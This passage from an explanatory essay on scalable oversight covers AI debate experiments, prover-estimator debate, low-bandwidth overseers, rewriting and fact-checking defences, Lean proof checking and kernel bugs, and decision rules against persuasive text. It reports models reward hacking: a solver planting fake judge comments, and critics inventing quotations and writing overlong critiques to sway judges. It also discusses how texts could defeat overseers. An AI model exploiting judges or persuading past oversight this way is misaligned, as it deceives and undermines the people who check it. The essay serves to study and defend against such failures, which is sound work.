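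After a debate, judges who gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in their verdict were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. An overseer could accept these confident verdicts and send the rest for a slower check, but only about 28% of verdicts were that confident.

### When one debater uses tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for weaknesses that a debater could exploit. Models debated who had committed the crime in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, bad logic or an early framing that influenced how later evidence was read. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using these tactics and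 moved none away from it.

Among 369 people, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. On the researchers' scale, an effect this large would reduce a truthful side's chance of winning from 60% to about 51%. If both sides used equally strong tricks, that chance would return to 60%, though nobody tested this.

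Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some of this even larger difference may come from one pair of stories being easier to solve, because each story had a fixed speaking order and each group had only two stories. The two figures average 52%, so judges in these debates did barely better than guessing.

The study is a weaker test of debate than its title suggests. To keep everything else the same, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's statements. The opponent answered the original, plainer version, so it never had a chance to point out the manipulation. The results show that an opponent's presence alone doesn't protect the judge, but they provide little evidence about whether an opponent who notices the manipulation would.

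### When the judge is a model

Developers will often want a model to judge, because training can require millions of verdicts. Carro and colleagues found that debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 as a judge and badly hurt Gemma, while most other models changed less. The better models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve.

Instructing a model to hold a false belief made it a much more stubborn judge. Claude Sonnet 4, given such an instruction, was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards. This is a crude imitation of a mistaken person, since a model told to believe something may only be following its instructions.

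Debate may succeed only if the debaters know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on questions with checkable answers. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), debate helped in that study only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

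An experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives the best evidence so far that an opponent can protect a judge during training. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right, and the solver received a higher reward when the judge approved. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which saw the solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it.

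Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The solver seems to have found something close to a master key for this judge, more elaborate than the empty answers that other model judges accepted.

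With a critic, the solver didn't develop this habit, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---:|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, or 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Preventing the later decline matters more, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

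But the critic also had an incentive to mislead the judge. With no length limit, it learned to win almost every time by swaying the judge with very long critiques. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver also started writing in capital letters and making accusations.

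More persuasive debaters don't always make judges more accurate. They did in the 2024 experiments, but Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters without restrictions on what they write will usually teach them to exploit the judge. They also describe 2026 work by two other groups. One group found that having a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic with best-of-$n$ added little. In the other group's work, training improved the solver, but the critic learned to win with bogus objections.

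### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Bob won the dispute about receipts because he knew which half contained the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when a debater doesn't know where the error is. In their experiments, people debated tricky physics questions, and a dishonest debater could build a long argument that everyone suspected was wrong, though no one could find the error.

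Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Let $x$ be a 600-digit product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time.

Alice splits the possible factors of $x$ into ten equal ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and Bob has to guess which. Alice then splits the range he picks into ten again. After about 300 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it divides $x$. Bob has roughly one chance in $10^{300}$ of having reached the right number, so he almost certainly loses, even though he was right and Alice knew it.

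Here, Bob could show the judge the result of the quick test. In a dispute about medicine or a large computer program, his doubt might come from a pattern he learned from millions of examples, which the judge can't follow. Alice doesn't need to know where her flaw is either, because she only has to break an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to answer.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

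In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and how their truth is connected. Alice then has to pick one and say whether his probability is too low, too high or about right. The next round is about that claim, and a person judges the last round.

If Bob gave a claim probability $\hat p$, Alice's gain on it is proportional to

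$$a\,(v-\hat p),$$

where $a$ is $+1$ if she called his probability too low, $-1$ if too high, and 0 if about right. In the last round, $v$ is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, $v$ depends on the probabilities that Bob gives for the claim's parts, so Alice can profit if he contradicts himself.

In the dispute about $x$, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but that there is no chance that all ten are empty. These estimates are consistent, because he thinks exactly one range contains a factor. Suppose Alice picks a range and calls 90% too low. If she can't tell the ranges apart, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

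$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

Alice's ignorance of the flaw used to protect her, but now it stops her from gaining an advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can choose probabilities whose errors she can't reliably exploit.

An honest Alice must also be able to win. This requires that her argument divide into claims she can answer and that it be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing, for some modest number $\rho$.

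Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has a $\rho$ of 10, because a 10% doubt about each step could mean that one of them is certainly wrong. Bob could then give an honest chain the same probabilities as a dishonest one. The method rejects both, which protects the judge but loses some true conclusions. Alice can avoid this loss if she finds a sturdier argument for the same conclusion.

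The guarantee is mathematical, and Bob could have to do far more work than Alice. The bound on his effort relative to hers includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each division. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The bound also grows with the number of rounds. Three new co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem. The theorem also assumes that the person judges the last claim correctly.

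### Mistakes that judges share

If judges' mistakes were independent, adding judges would help a lot. Seven people who are each wrong 20% of the time would reach a wrong majority verdict only about 3% of the time. But if all seven misread a handwritten 7 on a receipt as a 1, the majority verdict on that receipt will be wrong too.

Debate can make a judge's mistakes matter more, because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards them. A low average error rate then offers the judge little protection, as with any search.

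If the judge's mistake is predictable, an honest opponent also has a chance to prevent it. If Bob knows that the judge misreads handwriting, he can show her the bank's printed record instead of the receipt. This works only if other evidence exists and the rules let Bob decide what the judge looks at.

Carro and colleagues report that Irving and the UK AI Security Institute suggested in 2025 that debates use several judges. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later argued that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries with varied members might prevent this. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with people, adding up votes weighted by confidence raised groups' accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

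Experiments with panels of model judges give some support to the idea that variety matters. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. When the panel mixed different models, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. In the panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while in mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often. The models in a mixed panel may still share some mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text.

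### Warning the judge about a flaw she can't see

An opponent can sometimes make a hidden flaw visible. Nobody can see why a network calls an altered photograph an ostrich, but the opponent could subtract the original picture and brighten what is left to reveal the alteration. If a program fails only on a rare input, the opponent can run it on that input. The judge only has to recognise the result, without finding the flaw herself or understanding how it arose.

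When Bob can't produce anything like that, he can only say that the flaw exists. A critic who gains by winning will say this about good arguments too, so the judge learns nothing from it. She could treat Bob's failure to produce evidence as a bad sign, as a buyer might with a furnace salesman, but that is a mistake when the flaw is real and nobody can find it. It is more useful for Bob to give probabilities than accusations, because he loses if his doubts are unreasonable and Alice can show it.

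Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is right can have trouble convincing a judge. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train one critic to say whether solutions were right, and it learned to do this well. They trained another to persuade the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its verdicts were too erratic for the critic to learn from.

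In Liu and colleagues' study, the 30% of judges who correctly identified which side had used a trick were less likely to side with it (48%, compared with 63% for the other judges). Noticing the trick may have helped them discount it. But the researchers asked about tricks only after the verdict, so judges who had already rejected an argument may just have been more willing to call it biased. A better test would let the opponent name the trick before the verdict. It would also include false warnings about honest arguments, because otherwise a judge could appear to improve just by becoming suspicious of everyone.

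A warning from the opposing model protects the judge only if the judge can still act on it. Someone who knows that a statistic is invented can ignore it, but describing flashing lights to a viewer with photosensitive epilepsy while she watches them won't prevent a seizure. If a text could affect a judge as involuntarily as that, the warning would have to reach someone else before the judge read the text.

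## What can an overseer do to limit the force of any text?

An overseer can limit a text's power over her before she knows what it says. She can read only small parts of it, have someone restate it, or give up the power to act on it alone. Banks take the last approach when they require a second signature before a clerk can release a large payment, however moving the customer's story is. These measures don't require the overseer to know what a dangerous text looks like, which helps because a search may find one that nobody expected. But each also keeps out or weakens some good arguments.

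### Letting less through

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, worried about "attacks", texts that could turn a careful, helpful person into a saboteur. In *Universality and security amplification*, he points out that adding readers doesn't help if they are all alike, because ten copies of one person would all give way to the same argument. He proposed "security amplification", which means building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. The group would split every task into pieces so small that no member sees enough text for an attack.

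A low-bandwidth overseer is a group that divides up its work so that each member receives only a little information. For example, suppose the group wants to know whether a 40-page report justifies closing a factory. One member decides what to ask about the report without reading it, others each see a phrase and answer a small question about it, and others combine the answers, so nobody reads the whole report.

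There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible 20-bit messages. Ten people working 40-hour weeks could divide them up and try them all in about five months, at 30 seconds per message. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-word message carries about 1,200 bits and has some $10^{361}$ possible forms, too many to ever test.

Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that a set of $10^8$ possible messages contains no attack on a careful overseer, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. At six bits a word, those sets correspond to messages of about four and 17 words. Both numbers come from intuition, not measurement, and he isn't sure where between them attacks would appear.

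The limit has to cover everything a reader remembers. Ten 20-bit messages carry 200 bits in total, so a 20-bit limit holds only if each message goes to a reader who hasn't seen the others. This is easy to arrange with copies of a model but very hard with people. An overseer could also record a person's answer to every permitted message once, then look up the answers in a table that no text can change.

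Some skills are lost when work is divided like this. Christiano's example is translation. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, the quality falls, and after enough cutting the group no longer knows French and can only look words up in a dictionary. Small pieces can also hide a trick. An old joke goes, "Nothing is better than a long life, and a sandwich is better than nothing, so a sandwich is better than a long life." A member who sees only the pattern "X is better than Y, and Z is better than X, so Z is better than Y" will approve it. Only someone who sees the words can notice that "nothing" changes meaning.

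A group can also go wrong even when every member behaves well. If one member estimates what the user wants and another works out how best to achieve it, the group may pursue a crude guess about her wishes much too far. Christiano later wrote that his basic idea was still plausible, but that this way of dividing tasks couldn't work on its own.

A milder measure is to limit how much and how fast a persuader can write. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the slowed model wrote about 350 words per conversation, over 80% less than the unrestricted model's 1,900 or so, but the persuasive effect fell by only about 30%. Even 350 words carry about 2,000 bits, some 20 times Christiano's unsafe figure. A limit like this brings a model down to the level of a coached debater, which may be worth having but falls far short of the safety he wanted.

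For some tasks, a very narrow channel is enough. A model that forecasts floods could send only a whole number from 0 to 100, which takes less than seven bits. The model could still deliberately send a wrong number, but it would have no room for an argument, and the overseer could compare its numbers with what happened. She would lose its explanations, including any that would have helped her see she was asking the wrong question.

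### Reading something else

An overseer who needs text rather than just a number can have a second model rewrite the text before she sees it. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) uses a model to remove emotional language from arguments while keeping their stance, style and length.

But plain wording can mislead too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could tell if a proposed answer to a question about a picture was right. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when there was no explanation, 29.7% when there was a plain one and 29.9% when there was a deliberately persuasive one. The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques and had other models rate how rhetorical the results were. The ratings were unrelated to how much each technique misled the 14 models.

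Removing the explanations would therefore have helped these judges more than removing the rhetoric, which would have done little. The explanations mostly made the judges readier to accept any answer, right or wrong, and changed their overall accuracy by less than two points. But these judges could see the picture themselves, whereas an overseer with no other evidence needs the explanation. Some judges may also use explanations well. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna both rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

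She could instead have someone extract the factual claims and send each to a checker who never sees the argument. The wording of a claim can still affect the checker. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a model reword claims persuasively without changing whether they were true. They then gave small fact-checking models the reworded claims and the right evidence. On one collection of claims, rewording with a randomly chosen persuasion technique lowered accuracy by up to 17.9 points, compared with at most 10 for neutral paraphrases and other simple changes. When they picked the most damaging version of each claim, accuracy fell to between 13% and 16%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Someone should therefore restate each claim in plain words before the checker sees it.

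Models can reduce persuasive passages to short factual statements fairly well, but not perfectly. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 200 statements that models had produced this way, and both accepted about 91% as faithful. The researchers consider most of the errors minor, such as turning "Introduce the law!" into "The law will be introduced." That error could be serious for an overseer, because it changes a demand into a prediction.

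Checking claims one at a time also doesn't catch selective evidence. The persuader who showed ten heads out of 100 tosses would pass, because all ten were real. The checker has to ask what else the persuader knew, which is harder than confirming what he said. And a list of claims leaves out the reasoning that connects them, which may have been the best part of a good argument.

Telling the judge to ignore persuasive language is easier, but Hwang and colleagues found that it only partly works. Asking their judge to reason step by step tended to raise the inflated scores further, because the judge repeated the persuasive language in its reasoning.

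### A checker that ignores rhetoric

In mathematics, an overseer can give the argument to a program that responds only to its logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the system that mathematicians use most for this, works roughly as follows:

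1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement to be proved in Lean's language.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, with any tools they like.
3. Lean turns the proof into an object built out of basic logical steps.
4. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules and that the whole object proves exactly that statement.

For example, a proof of "if A and B, then A" is a procedure that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the first. The kernel only checks that the procedure returns a proof of A. Praise and expert endorsements make no difference because no rule mentions them. Unlike Carroll's Tortoise, the kernel always goes from the premises to the conclusion.

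Lean deliberately provides one way to get any goal accepted without a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) explains that a writer can type "sorry" where a proof should go, and Lean will treat the goal as finished. This is meant for unfinished work, and Lean warns about it, so a reviewer only has to check that no "sorry" remains.

Lean also protects an overseer from a persuader who makes 500 attempts and shows only the best one. If the kernel works correctly, it won't accept a proof of a false statement, so an accepted proof is equally good evidence however many attempts the model made.

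In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* as new results on open problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

Formal proof used to be too slow for work on this scale. Hales reports that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic's models took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is 13 million lines long, but nobody has to read it all because Lean checks it automatically.

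### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Somebody still has to read the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Xena Project gives a Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. This version is false, since $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

A mistake like this does little harm, because Lean will reject any proof of a false statement. It is more dangerous if the mistake makes the statement too easy. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number $n$ above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version for numbers from 6 up. In effect, it asks for primes $p$ and $q$ with

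$$(p+q)-n=0.$$

In ordinary arithmetic this is the same claim. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $6-20$ is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every $n$. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, since it proves the statement as written, but it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

Code from honest authors can also prove less than their text claims. Xena Project considers 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Xena Project sees no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but says people haven't done them systematically yet. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar check of 26 Lean files behind that website's own pages. Six kernels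 accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. That is far less to read than the proof, but a mistake could still go unnoticed. The Xena Project's author has met nobody who claims to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully.

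In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that no machine can guarantee a faithful translation of ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any computational problem. They also find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. This mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the written proof, but someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, as long as the formal statement is right. The result about translation covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a careful person checking one statement.

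The overseer's best protection is to choose the formal statement herself before any model starts looking for a proof, so that the persuader can't choose a version that suits him. Lean can then check, for example, that a program meets a specification. But she can't put most of her questions, such as whether a factory should close, into this form.

### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. He made it with an AI's help, and it exploited a mistake in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the mistake could make the kernel accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem". The exploit was a master key in the full sense, because it worked for every conclusion and on every copy of that kernel.

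An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the disproof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to an unrelated bug in an older version of nanoda. De Moura, who created Lean, says his team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

A second checker can catch mistakes that get past the main kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was unimpressed by second checkers and knew of no case where one had done this. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. A persuader who searches hard enough may still find a text that exploits one bug in the kernel and another in the second checker.

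Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them under human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. Users still have to trust the set theory behind that proof and the software that runs the kernel. But a kernel has far fewer places for a master key than a language model or a person does, and developers can repair it once they know what is wrong.

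### From verdict to action

Few decisions come down to a theorem, so an overseer will often have to rely on judges who can be fooled. She can at least use several. Suppose that each of three judges has a 10% chance of being fooled by a bad argument. If their mistakes are independent, all three are fooled $0.1^3=0.1\%$ of the time, and at least two are fooled

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=2.8\%$$

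of the time. Weaknesses that the judges share reduce this protection. The middle column below assumes that half of each judge's 10% comes from such a weakness.

| Rule for accepting | Independent mistakes | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least two judges agree | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| All three agree | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

When all three judges must agree, a persuader who searches needs to try about 1,000 texts on average to find one that works if the judges' mistakes are independent, but only 20 if half of the mistakes are shared. Finding judges who are better at avoiding the shared mistakes would help more than adding a fourth judge with the same weakness.

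Cai and colleagues found that explanations made 12 of their 14 judges more likely to accept answers, so different models share a weakness. But the most effective persuasion techniques varied considerably between judges, so a text tuned to one judge may be less effective on another.

Requiring judges to agree also means rejecting some good arguments. If each of three judges independently accepts 80% of good arguments, all three accept only 51%, while at least two accept 90%. The judges also need to decide separately, because if they discuss the text first, one who has been fooled may pass the argument on to the others.

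An overseer can also wait before deciding. Most of the effect in the UK experiments had disappeared five to ten months later, so a delay may leave her much less influenced. Nobody measured what remained after a day or a week, which are more practical delays. Good arguments fade from memory too, so she should use the time to look for evidence that the persuader didn't supply.

For irreversible steps, there is a case for a rule that no argument is enough by itself. Suppose a step brings a benefit $b$ if the argument for it is right and does harm $h$ if it is wrong. It is worth taking only if the chance that the argument is right is above

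$$\frac{h}{b+h}.$$

If a step would do 999 times as much harm if it's wrong as good if it's right, the overseer has to be at least 99.9% sure it's right before she takes it. Suppose she is wrong one time in a hundred when a persuader's text leaves her feeling certain. Then that feeling supports only 99% confidence, which isn't enough to justify the step. She needs evidence that the persuader couldn't influence, such as a measurement by someone who hasn't read the text.

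The rule can't have an exception for unusually good arguments, because a persuader would argue that his was one. This means the rule will sometimes do harm by blocking a correct argument. For example, an engineer may have worked out correctly that a dam will fail tonight. A sensible rule would let her argument trigger an evacuation, since people can go home again, but not the demolition of the dam. A rule is harder to write when doing nothing is also irreversible, as it may be for a patient who needs surgery.

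Persuading the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box games would not have been enough for a release if someone who hadn't seen the conversation had also needed to agree.

### Labels, warnings and detectors

Labeling AI-written text is easier than changing how an organization makes decisions, but the evidence suggests it may not weaken the text's influence. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages that a model had written. Most of those told that an AI was the author believed it, but the label didn't measurably reduce the messages' effect. A label might even make a chatbot more persuasive in conversation, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to one. Labeling AI text can still be right, because people may want to know who is talking to them.

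Inoculation means teaching people about manipulative techniques before they meet them. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2022 that short videos about common tricks made viewers somewhat better at recognizing them, even when the videos ran as adverts on YouTube. But people who recognize a trick may still misjudge whether a claim is true. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any news item false, including true ones, rather than better at telling true from false.

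Warning models has had similar results. Cai and colleagues found that warning model judges, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

A program could also flag persuasive text before anyone reads it. Modzelewski and colleagues tested four models as detectors on about 65,000 AI-written texts in six languages. They scored the detectors on how many persuasive texts they found and how many of the texts they flagged were persuasive. In English, the scores were 9.75% higher for persuasion that models wrote freely than for human persuasion, but about 20% lower when the models were told to be subtle. A persuader using search would soon learn to be subtle, because he could discard every candidate the detector flagged.

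This kind of detector also has the wrong target if Cai and colleagues' result holds more widely. It detects rhetoric, but plain explanations misled their judges as often as rhetorical ones did. It would also flag a doctor's heartfelt and correct advice to stop smoking.

### If a master key existed

Suppose someone found a text that made anyone who read it accept whatever claim was attached. Labels, warnings and inoculation would not help, because the overseer would still read the text. Adding human judges would not help either if they all read it. Against weaker texts, these measures can make a search take longer and use more resources, but they have no effect once a search has found a text like this one. Delay would help only if the text's effect wore off.

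An overseer might limit a text's force by reading a plain summary instead of the original. The summary would probably remove any force that came from an exact sequence of words, but if it was faithful, it would preserve any that came from the content. The model that wrote the summary would also have to read the original, so this approach requires that the text not work on that model.

An overseer who limits how much text any one reader sees would be safe if the key was longer than that limit. If the key was shorter, testing every permitted message in advance would reveal it, at some risk to the testers. Lean's proof-checking kernel would be safe from a text that works only on people, but the overseer would still have to choose the formal statement before the persuader could influence her.

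Rules about action, such as requiring two people with separate keys, could also hold, because a reader who accepts a text's claim still has only one key. But she may try to get the rule changed or urge her colleagues to read the text. The people who hold the other keys and the people who can change the rules must therefore never see the text, and the reader should be able to send them only a yes or a no.
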